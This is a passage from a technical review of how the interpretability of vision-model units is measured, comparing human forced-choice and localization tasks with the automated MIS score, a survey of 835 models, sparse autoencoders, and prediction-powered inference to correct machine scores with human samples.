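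With harder queries, the ranking of the nine IMI models changes mostly in the middle. GoogLeNet stays first and Clip ResNet-50 second, and the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt-B stay in the last three places. ResNet-50 falls from third to sixth, while Robust ResNet-50 rises from fifth to third and DenseNet-201 from sixth to fourth. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 0.83. Comparisons between neighboring models therefore depend on how extreme the queries are. People have rated only two of the nine models on harder queries, so we can't compare the new order with a human ranking.

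For those two models, people's accuracy also fell on harder queries. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that with feature visualizations as explanations, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people found easiest in the standard task were not reliably the ones on which they stayed most accurate on harder queries. A high HIS is therefore a poor guide to whether people can predict the unit's response to less extreme photographs.

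People may still have understood these units, because the harder queries may not contain the feature. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each makes up about 0.1% of the photographs. If a unit responds to only one class, its 98th-percentile photograph will show a different class, and even a person who understands the unit completely can only guess.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel worried that their harder task might be unfair because the strongest activations could form a separate peak with its own meaning. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder queries should reflect the same kind of behavior as the easy ones. But a smooth curve doesn't show that the photographs along it share any content. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that describes units in words, the descriptions fit the top 0.1% of photographs well, but the top 1% and 5% showed quite different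 concepts. Color descriptions continued to fit better than object descriptions, as one would expect if the collection has many red things and few photographs of any particular object.

Choosing queries by activation instead of percentile would make the test fairer. A photograph that activates a unit half as strongly as the unit's top photograph must contain something the unit responds to, whether it ranks 500th or 50,000th. If people failed on those queries, that would be strong evidence that they don't understand the unit.

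Looking only at the extremes can also hide units that people would understand. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that methods based on the highest activations can label a set of units uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. The pattern at the extremes can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that for many neurons of BERT, an older language model, the most activating sentences in each dataset formed a clear pattern, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. The forced-choice task takes its explanation images and queries from the same dataset, so it can't reveal when a pattern holds only for that dataset.

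### Where in the picture?

A test can separate features that occur together, such as feathers and beaks, only within a single photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Using nine explanation images, people had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

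Participants were right 66 to 68% of the time, with little difference between photographs and feature visualizations. Without any explanation images they were right 60% of the time, perhaps because a patch over the main object looks more damaging than one over the sky. The explanations therefore added only six to eight points. In Borowski and colleagues' sorting task, on the same network, photographs added about 40 points. The units and raters differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people often sort photographs correctly without knowing which part matters.

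Colin and colleagues built two tasks to replace forced choice, one about where a feature is and one about what it is. They applied both to six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

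They tested features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on each model's last layer, rather than neurons. The SAE for ViT-S had 3,840 features, and the SAEs for the other models had 7,680 each. They kept the features that mattered most for classifying a shared set of images and dropped those that were active on most inputs. This left 545 to 1,305 features per model, nearly 5,900 in all.

For each feature, participants saw a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap of where the feature was active in each photograph. The heatmaps were made with RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the activation changes. These participants had more information than IMI raters, who saw no heatmaps.

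In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature. The score, called localizability, starts from the share *p* of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one. Let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

- score = 0.5 · *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*
- score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

If 70% of the pixels have values below the average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 85% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.30, or 0.75.

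A click at a random place scores 0.75 − 0.5*m* on average, even though Colin and colleagues set the heatmap's average to 0.5 so that chance would mean the same for every model. That score is 0.40 in this example and lower still for features confined to a small area. People don't click at random, though. They may well click on the main object, which would be right for many features whether or not they understood them. A condition without explanations, like the one that gave 60% in the patch experiment, would show how much this raises scores.

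In the second task, participants described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The nameability score is the average cosine similarity, computed with CLIP, a model that can compare text with images, between the description and nine small crops around the places where the feature was most active. Scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with a different feature's image scores 0.19 on average. A later version of the paper calls this measure plausibility and adds a second one, agreement, which uses a language embedding instead.

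About 440 people took part through Prolific, an online study platform, and 377 passed the checks. They gave about 13,400 usable answers, including 4,470 descriptions of roughly 300 features per model. The table gives the median for the two scores and the average for confidence. Its third column shows the click scores again, but for heatmaps made with a second method, HSIC.

| Model | Localizability | Localizability with HSIC | Nameability | Confidence |
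|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on both scores and with either kind of heatmap. The evidence is weaker for Colin and colleagues' broader claim that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones, because ViT-S, another supervised model, only matches DINOv3 and CLIP on localizability and falls behind both with the second heatmap method. People are most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they are worst at locating them.

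The two scores correlate at 0.84 across the six models. Neither correlates significantly with how well a model classifies or segments images. Localizability rises with locality, a measure of how tightly a feature's activation is concentrated in one area (Spearman 0.91). Both are computed from the same heatmaps, but random clicks score lower on concentrated features, so the scoring rule alone would make localizability fall as locality rises. Localizability also rises with a model's agreement with people about broad categories (0.84), but not with its agreement about finer visual similarity (−0.41, not significant). With only six models, adding a few more could change any of these correlations considerably.

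The finer judgments come from NIGHTS, the image triplets that people rated to train DreamSim. The correlation concerns the models under study, while DreamSim compares their photographs in the MIS, so the correlation doesn't show that DreamSim is a bad rater.

Colin and colleagues didn't compute the MIS for their features, so no one knows whether it would rank the six models the same way. Their only direct link to the forced-choice results is the control experiment on ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The type of unit could also change a ranking. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), the same group compared neurons with features from methods such as SAEs and concluded that studying neurons can hide differences between models. The MIS also works for SAE features, so someone could score all 5,900 features and look for those with a high MIS that people can't locate. However, most features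 received only one or two clicks, so this comparison would be reliable only for groups of features.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice has advantages over measures of localizability and nameability. The unit's activation determines which answer is right, so nobody has to decide what the feature is. Localizability depends on the choice of heatmap, and changing the heatmap changed the ranking of the models. Nameability depends on CLIP's scores and on people having words for what they see. In one example, the description "stingray" scored 0.26 on the crops and the more precise "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29, a gain larger than the difference between the best and worst models.

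Klindt and colleagues also make a philosophical argument for the task. They point out that for many everyday concepts nobody has found necessary and sufficient conditions, and that interpretability is closely tied to human judgment. They therefore prefer to measure what people can do instead of first defining what it means to understand a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel add that the task closely resembles interpretability researchers' practice of looking at strongly activating images and forming an opinion.

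These arguments support measuring behavior, but clicking is behavior too, so they don't favor sorting over clicking. The task only partly resembles research practice, because a researcher who has looked at the images normally goes on to say what the unit detects, and the task never checks whether that statement is true. The weakest argument is that forced choice gives comparable numbers. The 50% baseline holds for someone who guesses blindly, but the control experiment found two other baselines, one in each of two models.

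Researchers can easily correct for differences in baseline between models by measuring each model's baseline. The corrected task would still be the best option for scoring individual units, since thirty quick answers give a usable score for a unit. Testing claims about what a feature is or where it is requires the other tasks.

### What the numbers support

An HIS of 0.90 supports only the claim that, after seeing nine of the photographs that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least, people can tell another photograph of the first kind from one of the second about 90% of the time. An MIS of 0.90 predicts that result, with the errors already described. Showing that people know the unit's feature would also require evidence that they didn't succeed by elimination and that they can find the feature within a picture. A test of whether they can predict the unit's behavior in general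 would need query images that activate the unit to an ordinary degree, preferably from another collection.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists two measures of practical usefulness that a sorting score can't replace: how much an explanation improves people's chances of repairing a model's error, and how consistently different people interpret the same explanation. Two raters can both choose the bird image while one believes the unit detects wings and the other believes it detects sky. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn of safety risks if people take a high MIS as a sign that a model is transparent and can be trusted.

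A low HIS supports a stronger conclusion than a high one. The standard task uses the most extreme photographs, gives immediate feedback and accepts correct answers however people reach them. If people still do little better than chance, they haven't learned from those photographs what the unit responds to, although a different kind of explanation might help them.

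## What has scoring millions of units shown?

Researchers can use an automated score to study questions that would be too expensive to study with human raters, such as whether more accurate models are harder to understand. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 image models, an average of about 84,000 units per model. They left out constant units and each model's first and last layers, and in vision transformers they scored only the linear layers in each attention head. Nearly all the models come from timm, a public library of image classifiers. They differ in architecture and training data, but all had at least their final training on ImageNet.

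### Small differences between models

Models' average MIS ranges from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet has the highest average, at 0.908, which fits its reputation among researchers as an unusually interpretable network. The averages differ most at the two ends of the ranking, while the hundreds of models in between have very similar averages.

The most interpretable units score about equally well across models, with a 95th percentile near 0.95 in most of them. The least interpretable units differ much more, with a 5th percentile close to 0.5 in some models and close to 0.8 in others. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel plotted the scores of fifteen models with narrow, medium and wide spreads. In most of these models, the scores form a single peak with a tail toward low values. The models with the widest spread have a similar main peak but also a second, smaller one just above 0.5, the score expected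 from guessing.

A fairly small group of near-chance units is enough to explain the differences in average score between models. For example, if near-chance units average 0.55 and all other units average 0.90, a model with 9% near-chance units averages 0.87, and one with 29% averages 0.80. So a low average doesn't mean that a typical unit is hard to interpret, and a researcher who can choose which units to study may find as many interpretable units in a low-ranked model as in a high-ranked one.

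Some units may score near chance because of how the survey defines a unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel show one of the worst units from each of the four models with the widest spread, three ResMLPs and a GMixer. These networks cut a picture into 196 patches, and some of their layers mix information between patches. Three of the four published units come from such layers, where each output corresponds to a place in the picture. If the survey counted each output as a unit, these units would respond to whatever is in that place, so there would be no reason to expect their photographs to have anything in common. The three units are numbered 61, 127 and 166, all below 196, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

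### Can the score rank models this close together?

The validation on IMI compared model averages from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the lowest probably come from the harder runs of the human experiment. The survey's averages cover little more than a third of that range, so the high correlation on IMI doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking of the survey's models.

Chance hardly affects the survey's averages. With 84,000 units and a standard deviation of 0.12 between units, the standard error is 0.0004. But scoring more units doesn't remove systematic errors. If DreamSim slightly underrates every unit that responds to backgrounds, the average for a model with many such units will be too low.

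The IMI results give a rough size for these errors. If the fourteen averages have a standard deviation of 0.07, a correlation of 0.98 leaves a typical error of 0.014. Having only 84 units per model and thirty answers per unit would by itself produce an error of about 0.010. Because the squares of independent errors add, the systematic error would also be about 0.010.

Two models whose averages differ by 0.03 would then be in the right order about 98% of the time, but only 64% of the time if they differ by 0.005. The survey can therefore separate the top of the ranking from the bottom, but the order in the crowded middle is unreliable. Errors could also be larger for architectures not in IMI, such as ResMLP. The ranking also depends on the choice of queries, since harder queries change the order even among the nine IMI models.

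### Accuracy

Models that classify ImageNet photographs more accurately tend to have lower average scores. The Pearson correlation is −0.54 in the paper's figure and −0.5 in its text, and the Spearman correlation is −0.59 or −0.55. Accuracy accounts for 25 to 29% of the variation in the averages. Input image size shows no relation to the score.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also list the models for which no other model is better on both accuracy and MIS.

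| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS as printed |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.97% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| ECA-ResNet-101, pruned | 82.00% | 0.985 |
| EVA-02, small | 85.72% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B with 8-pixel patches | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 86.41% | 0.870 |
| CAFormer-S36, more training data | 86.86% | 0.870 |
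| CAFormer-B36, more training data | 88.06% | 0.864 |
| BEiT v2, large | 88.39% | 0.39 |

Two of the scores must be misprints. The pruned ECA-ResNet-101's average of 0.985 is far above the reported maximum of 0.91. With that score, it would also beat the three models above it on both measures, so they couldn't be in the table. Swapping two digits gives 0.895, which fits between its neighbors. The 0.39 for BEiT v2 is below chance and far below the reported minimum of 0.80. It may be 0.839 with a digit missing.

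In the other rows, MIS falls only slightly as accuracy rises to 85%. The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its MIS is only 0.007 lower. MIS falls more steeply above 85%, where most of the models are transformers or contain transformer layers. High accuracy and a high MIS are therefore compatible over most of the range, and the negative correlation describes how existing models happen to differ.

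Something other than accuracy may be lowering the score, because the most accurate models in timm also tend to be newer, larger and trained on more data. The 835 models are also not independent observations, because at least eighteen are versions of the plain ResNet-50, with the same architecture but different training recipes. Comparing accuracy and MIS among only these versions would remove the effect of architecture, and their scores already exist.

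The correlation could also come from a small bias in the MIS. If the 835 averages have a standard deviation of about 0.02, as their range suggests, a model one standard deviation above the mean in accuracy is expected to score only 0.011 below the mean MIS. Random errors would weaken the correlation, but an error that lowers scores more for more accurate models could produce all of it, even if that error were no larger than the systematic error estimated above.

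Human studies have compared too few models to settle whether interpretability is related to performance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no sign that better classifiers are more interpretable across nine models, and Colin and colleagues found no correlation with performance among six transformers. But a correlation has to be stronger than 0.67 to be statistically significant with nine models, and stronger than 0.81 with six. Either study would usually fail to detect a true correlation of −0.54.

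### Layers

The survey also compares types of layer. Linear layers score highest on average, followed by convolutional layers and two types of normalization layer, BatchNorm and then LayerNorm. The differences are small, but they are statistically significant because the survey contains so many scores.

The type of layer may not cause these differences. Most networks use either LayerNorm or BatchNorm, so comparing the two partly means comparing architectures. The gap between convolutional and BatchNorm layers can't show that BatchNorm makes a unit harder to interpret, because a trained BatchNorm layer only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, which leaves the MIS unchanged. A BatchNorm layer directly after a convolution must therefore have the same scores as the convolution, so any real difference has to come from BatchNorm layers in other positions or from networks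 that don't use BatchNorm.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also report that deeper and wider layers are more interpretable. Depth is a layer's relative position in its network, and width is its number of units relative to the network's other layers. For the main plots, the team sorted the layers by depth into 30 groups of equal size, or by width into five, and computed the correlation from the group averages. An appendix gives the correlations without grouping.

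| Pearson correlation with the MIS | Depth, grouped | Depth, ungrouped | Width, grouped | Width, ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear layers | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| BatchNorm | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| LayerNorm | 0.86 | 0.39 | not reported | not reported |
| GroupNorm | −0.19 | −0.08 | not reported | not reported |

Grouping raises the correlations because averaging removes most of the variation between layers of similar depth or width. What remains is the trend, and even a weak trend looks almost perfect once the variation around it is gone. For narrow groups, the two correlations are related by

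*r*(ungrouped) ≈ *r*(grouped) · √*b*

where *b* is the share of the variation in layer scores that lies between the groups. For depth in convolutional and linear layers, 0.38 = 0.85 · √*b* gives *b* = 0.20. So knowing a layer's depth removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about its score, and four fifths of the variation is between layers at about the same depth. For width, a straight line explains only 7% of the variation.

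Scores start high in a network's earliest layers, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise steadily for most of the rest, and drop again in the last tenth. A single correlation between depth and score doesn't capture this pattern. In the human data, too, depth was only weakly related to a layer's score, except in the two CLIP models.

The result for width is based on only five group averages. Across these groups, width and the MIS have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 for convolutional and linear layers together, and a random ordering of five numbers would give a correlation of at least 0.70 about 12% of the time. In the workshop version, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel analyzed the two layer types separately and found grouped Pearson correlations of 0.83 for convolutional layers and 0.97 for linear layers. But the median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile of the scores are all higher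 in wider layers, so a few unusual units can't explain the trend.

Width matters because, under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units and so have to spread features over shared units. A wider layer would need to do this less, and each of its units could represent one thing. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel take their result as a hint that making layers wider, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable. But they warn that width may be correlated with depth. Convolutional networks usually become wider toward the end, so the score could rise with width only because it rises with depth.

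The survey allows a more direct comparison between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which is the same network with wider layers inside its blocks. WideResNet-50 ranks just below ResNet-50. The gap is too small to be strong evidence, but the result doesn't support the advice. A proper test would train the same network at several widths and compare the scores.

### A network during training

To study where interpretable units come from, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (one epoch is one pass through the training photographs) and computed the MIS after each. The average MIS is already above chance before training, apparently because of the units that depend on color. It reaches about 0.93 after one epoch, then declines for the rest of training while accuracy rises.

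The score of 0.93 is higher than that of any fully trained model in the survey. By this measure, a network that has seen each photograph once and still classifies images poorly is more interpretable than GoogLeNet.

The later layers account for most of the increase in the first epoch, while the early layers don't improve at all. In the workshop version, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel reported that the last BatchNorm layer of each block improved most, but they dropped this from the final paper. The finding was probably an artifact. Each of these layers follows a convolution and should have the same scores as that convolution, unless its multipliers are zero. Many training recipes start these multipliers at zero, which makes the units constant before training, so they appear to improve greatly afterward.

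Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the decline reflects the order in which a network learns features. At first the network improves fastest by detecting simple features such as colors and shapes, which are weakly related to certain classes. Blue in an image, for example, makes a fish more likely. People understand such features easily. Later the network replaces them with more complex features that help classification more but are harder to interpret.

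To support this explanation, the paper shows the photographs for five units whose scores dropped sharply. The photographs share an obvious visual feature after the first epoch and a less clear one after the last. These examples illustrate the explanation but hardly test it, because the team chose the units for their falling scores, and any unit with a falling MIS will have photographs that DreamSim rates as less alike.

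A rival explanation is that the MIS is biased toward simple features. A unit that responds to blue scenes gets a high score easily, while DreamSim may miss the small parts that more complex units respond to. The score would then fall during training even though people understood the units as well as before. The same bias could explain the correlation with accuracy across models, if more accurate models have more complex features.

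Both explanations predict the curve that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found, so more machine scores of the same kind won't distinguish between them, but human ratings of the same units after the first and last epochs would. If people's scores fell as much as the MIS, the units would really have become harder to sort. If they fell less, the difference would be the bias. The IMI data can't replace this experiment because all nine of its models had finished training.

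Part of the decline is probably real, because people also found the lowest-scoring units of a fully trained ResNet-50 hard to interpret. They wouldn't have if DreamSim had just missed what those units have in common.

### Sparse autoencoders

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work as researchers hope, their features should score higher than a layer's original units. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive. Some studies find SAE features more interpretable than neurons, and others find them unstable and fragile.

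Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tried SAEs on two layers. The first, from GoogLeNet, already had an average MIS of 0.912. They trained ordinary SAEs and a variant called gated SAEs, varying the size and sparsity. The gated SAEs reproduced the network's behavior better for the same number of active features, but the two types had similar MIS, and neither scored clearly higher than the original layer.

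The second layer, from ResNet-50, started at 0.854, and its best SAE reached 0.922 with ten times as many features as the layer has units. The average rose from 0.892 with 233 features active at once to 0.916 with 99, then stayed between 0.915 and 0.922 as the SAE became sparser, down to 35 active features. Even the least sparse version beat the original layer, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the best of the eight settings.

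The two results are compatible if SAEs help mainly in layers whose units are already hard to interpret. Two layers are too few to establish this, and the paper presents the experiment as exploratory. Testing SAEs on the survey's low-ranked models would be a good next step.

Most SAE features also have an activation of exactly zero on many photographs, so the 200 "least activating" photographs are an arbitrary choice among thousands of ties. If the software picks them at random, they have no common theme. The negative images of ordinary units do, which raises those units' scores, so SAE features would look worse than they are. If the software breaks ties by file order, SAE features could instead look better than they are. ImageNet's files are sorted by class, so all the negative images could show the same kind of fish, and nearly every feature would get a high score by elimination. Anyone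 who compares SAE features with ordinary units should check how the code handles ties.

### Using the score to test a theory

Later work has used the MIS as a proxy for something other than human performance. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, October 2026) used it to test a theory of when networks learn interpretable units. Klindt also helped develop the MIS.

The theory assumes that hidden variables, such as the presence of wheels or the color of an object, underlie the data. Zhou and Klindt prove that under certain conditions the best solution for a classifier is to give each variable its own neuron, which they call disentangled. The conditions include activations that are never negative, a preference for low activations, and exactly as many neurons as variables. If two systems trained on similar data have both learned the variables, a disentangled neuron in one should have a counterpart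 in the other.

Nobody knows the true variables behind real photographs, so Zhou and Klindt used a neuron's MIS as a proxy for how disentangled it is. For each neuron, they then found the neuron in the second system whose activity correlated most strongly with it, and used the strength of that correlation to measure the match. The theory predicts that neurons with a higher MIS have better matches.

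The prediction held in image models. Zhou and Klindt compared VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers on 50,000 photographs and found that the relation was positive for all twelve ordered pairs. These results are weaker evidence than twelve independent tests, because each model appears in six of the pairs.

It was weaker in three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. Zhou and Klindt gave them the 100,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia, one at a time, and measured similarity between words with GPT-2's embeddings instead of DreamSim. They write that this avoids circularity, but GPT-2 is also one of the models they scored. Nearly all the predicted answers were correct, so Zhou and Klindt had to compare the values before the sigmoid to see differences between neurons.

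For the brain, Zhou and Klindt used published recordings of 58 neurons in one macaque and 110 in another, made while the animals viewed 3,200 images. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects. The correlation between MIS and match was 0.158 in one direction (*p* = 0.099) and 0.135 in the other (*p* = 0.31). Both are positive, as predicted, but neither is statistically significant. Zhou and Klindt conclude that more disentangled units are more likely to reappear in another system in all three settings, but the macaque data don't yet support that conclusion for the brain.

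Even a strong correlation would have other possible explanations. Noise in a recording makes a neuron's top images look less alike and weakens its correlation with every other neuron, so noisy neurons would have both a low MIS and poor matches. In image models, simple features such as color could have both a high MIS and a good match because every network learns them. Zhou and Klindt also changed the task, with 100 reference images and ten queries for each, so the validation on IMI doesn't directly apply to their version. That validation also concerned how well people sort photographs, not whether a neuron encodes a single variable. A neuron for musical instruments could encode one variable perfectly and still get a low MIS.

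## How can a small human sample correct the machine score?

Some of the survey's findings, such as the lower MIS of more accurate models, could come from a small bias in the score. Researchers can measure such a bias by asking people to rate a random sample of the same units, and then remove it from the machine's average:

1. Compute the MIS of every unit in the model.
2. Draw a random sample of units and collect human answers to their forced-choice tasks.
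3. Subtract each sampled unit's MIS from its HIS, and average these gaps.
4. Add the average gap to the average MIS of all units.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. For *N* units with machine scores and a sample of *n* units with human scores as well, the estimate is

corrected average = mean MIS of all *N* units + mean of (HIS − MIS) over the *n* sampled units

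Suppose a model's units have an average MIS of 0.85. In a sample of 100 of these units, the average is 0.86 by machine and 0.82 by human rating. The human average is 0.04 lower, so the corrected average for all units is 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81.

The correction works because the gap between human and machine scores in a random sample is, on average, the gap in the whole model. It doesn't matter why the machine is wrong. A poor machine score makes the corrected average less precise, but doesn't make it systematically too high or too low.

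### How much human work this saves

The squared standard error of the corrected average is

σ²(MIS)/*N* + σ²(gap)/*n*

where σ² is the variance between units. The first term is negligible when a model has thousands of units. The method therefore helps if the gaps vary less than the human scores do.

With 100 sampled units and a standard deviation of 0.14 in the HIS, human scores alone give a standard error of 0.14/√100, or 0.014. If the MIS has the same spread and a correlation of 0.80 with the HIS, the gaps between the two scores have a standard deviation of 0.089, and the corrected machine score has a standard error of only 0.0089.

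One can do slightly better by giving the machine score less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

corrected average = mean HIS of the sample + λ · (mean MIS of all units − mean MIS of the sample)

In this form, the machine score shows whether the sampled units are easier than usual, and the formula adjusts the human average accordingly. With a weight of 0, the machine score has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is 0.8, which changes the estimate from 0.81 to 0.812 and lowers the standard error to 0.0084. Reaching the same precision with human ratings alone would take 278 units.

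Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb from this formula: the number of human-rated units needed falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between machine and human scores. A correlation of 0.80 reduces the number by 64%. The remaining 36% are still needed because the gap between the two scores can't be estimated without human ratings.

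The table applies both versions to the three similarity models, assuming that each gives scores with a spread of 0.14.

| Similarity model | Correlation with HIS | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | 100 rated units count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.50 | 0.0140 | 0.0121 | 133 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.0108 | 0.0100 | 196 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.0089 | 0.0084 | 278 |

With λ = 1, LPIPS does not reduce the number of human ratings needed, and a worse similarity model would make the estimate less precise than one based on human scores alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the weight λ to prevent this loss of precision.

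The saving of two thirds also assumes thirty answers per unit. Someone who needs only a model's average can spread the same number of answers over more units. The next table shows this for 3,000 answers, which would cost about 375 dollars at the rate used in the GoogLeNet estimate. It assumes people are right 83% of the time.

| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error, people alone | Standard error with the MIS |
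|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.0140 | 0.0084 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.0076 | 0.0067 |

Three answers on each of a thousand units give a better estimate of the average, even without the MIS, than thirty answers on each of a hundred units with it. Spreading the answers takes raters no extra effort, since each trial concerns a different unit anyway. In the last row, the MIS reduces the number of answers needed by only about a fifth, because most of the remaining error comes from raters' chance mistakes, which no machine score can predict. Thirty answers per unit make sense when a study also needs scores for individual units.

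### What the sample must look like

The sample has to be random. The 168 units that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel picked for their extreme scores can't show the average gap between machine and human scores, because the gap may be different for ordinary units.

The IMI units were drawn at random layer by layer, which gave units from narrow layers a higher chance of selection. To correct a model's average over all units, researchers would have to weight each rated unit by the size of its layer. They could then correct the averages of the nine IMI models without any new ratings.

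The formulas also require a machine score that doesn't depend on the human answers used for the correction. The MIS nearly meets this condition, since only α came from IMI. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that future versions could adjust the similarity model to human answers. Researchers who did this would need to use different units for the adjustment and the correction, or split the units into parts and score each part with a model trained on the rest.

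Very small samples cause another problem if researchers choose λ from the same units. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that the usual estimate of the error is then always smaller than the estimate for human scores alone, so even a useless machine score seems to help. On average, a useless score would appear to reduce the variance by about 1% with 100 units and about 11% with ten.

### When the gap differs between models

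Suppose model A has an average MIS of 0.88 and model B has 0.85, but people score 0.05 below the machine on A and 0.01 below it on B. The corrected averages are 0.83 for A and 0.84 for B, so B now ranks slightly above A.

A researcher who measured the gap only on A and applied it to both models would get 0.83 and 0.80. The lead would still be 0.03, because adding the same number to both averages doesn't change the difference. A comparison therefore needs a separate human sample for each model.

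Both corrections contribute error to the difference between the models. With 100 rated units per model, each average has a standard error of 0.0084, and the difference has a standard error of 0.012. The corrected difference between A and B is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.013. This interval excludes the 0.03 lead that A had in the machine scores, but it includes zero, so either model could be ahead.

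Chen and colleagues also give a formula for the sample size. A study with thirty answers per unit needs about 123 rated units per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03, compared with 342 without the machine score. Detecting a difference of 0.01 requires about 1,100 per model. Many of the 835 models in the survey differ by less than that, so ranking the closely scored models in the middle would require many human ratings even with the machine score.

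Testing for a trend across models costs less than ranking them. Prediction-powered inference also works for regression slopes. One computes the slope of the MIS against accuracy over all models, then adds the slope of the gap against accuracy in the human sample. If the gap rose by 0.011 for each standard deviation of accuracy, bias would explain the survey's whole trend. With the spreads assumed above, about 500 rated units, each from a different model, would give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that large. At thirty answers per unit, this would cost under 2,000 dollars.

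### Making human answers go further

Another way to reduce the cost is to get more information from each human answer. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for text explanations of units. It measures the quality of an explanation such as "lizard" by the correlation, over all images in a dataset, between the unit's activation and whether the image contains a lizard. Computing this correlation exactly requires people to check every image. The paper's first version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimates that this would cost about 600 dollars for one unit and one explanation.

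Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample of images may contain no examples of a concept such as "lizard". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, to guess which images contain the concept. They show people mainly images where both this guess and the unit's activation are far from average, then give the overrepresented images less weight in the calculation. This reduces the number of images people need to check by a factor of about 13.

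They also use Bayes' rule to combine each image's ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. Workers on Mechanical Turk were wrong in about 13% of ratings. If a concept has a prior probability of 1% and two workers report it, the probability that it is present is only 31%. With a prior of 50%, it would be 98%. Taking the prior from SigLIP reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods make the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The first version estimated a factor of 150.

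SigLIP's mistakes matter more in the second method because it supplies the prior, so they enter the result directly. When SigLIP is used to choose images instead, the weights compensate for poor choices and the result is mainly less precise, as in prediction-powered inference. In the first version's study of a vision transformer, the best explanation method scored 0.15 with the same prior for every image and 0.24 with SigLIP's prior. That method had also used SigLIP to generate its explanations, although it ranked first with either prior.

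The savings would be much smaller in the forced-choice task, where right answers aren't rare. Suppose raters answer correctly 95% of the time for half of a model's units and 70% of the time for the other half. Answers vary more for the harder units, so the best split collects more answers for them, but it needs only 11% fewer answers in total than an equal split.

Pooling the ratings of each task would distort the HIS, because errors in the forced-choice task are what researchers want to measure, not noise to remove as in the lizard study. If people answer a task correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time, so the unit would look more interpretable than it is.

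The MIS still helps to estimate an individual unit's score. With a spread of 0.14 in the HIS, thirty human answers estimate a unit's true score with a typical error of 0.065, while the best prediction from the MIS has a typical error of about 0.054. Weighting the two estimates by their precision reduces the error to 0.041. For example, if the MIS predicts 0.80 and thirty people score 0.70, the combined estimate is 0.76.

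### Testing whether a machine can replace raters

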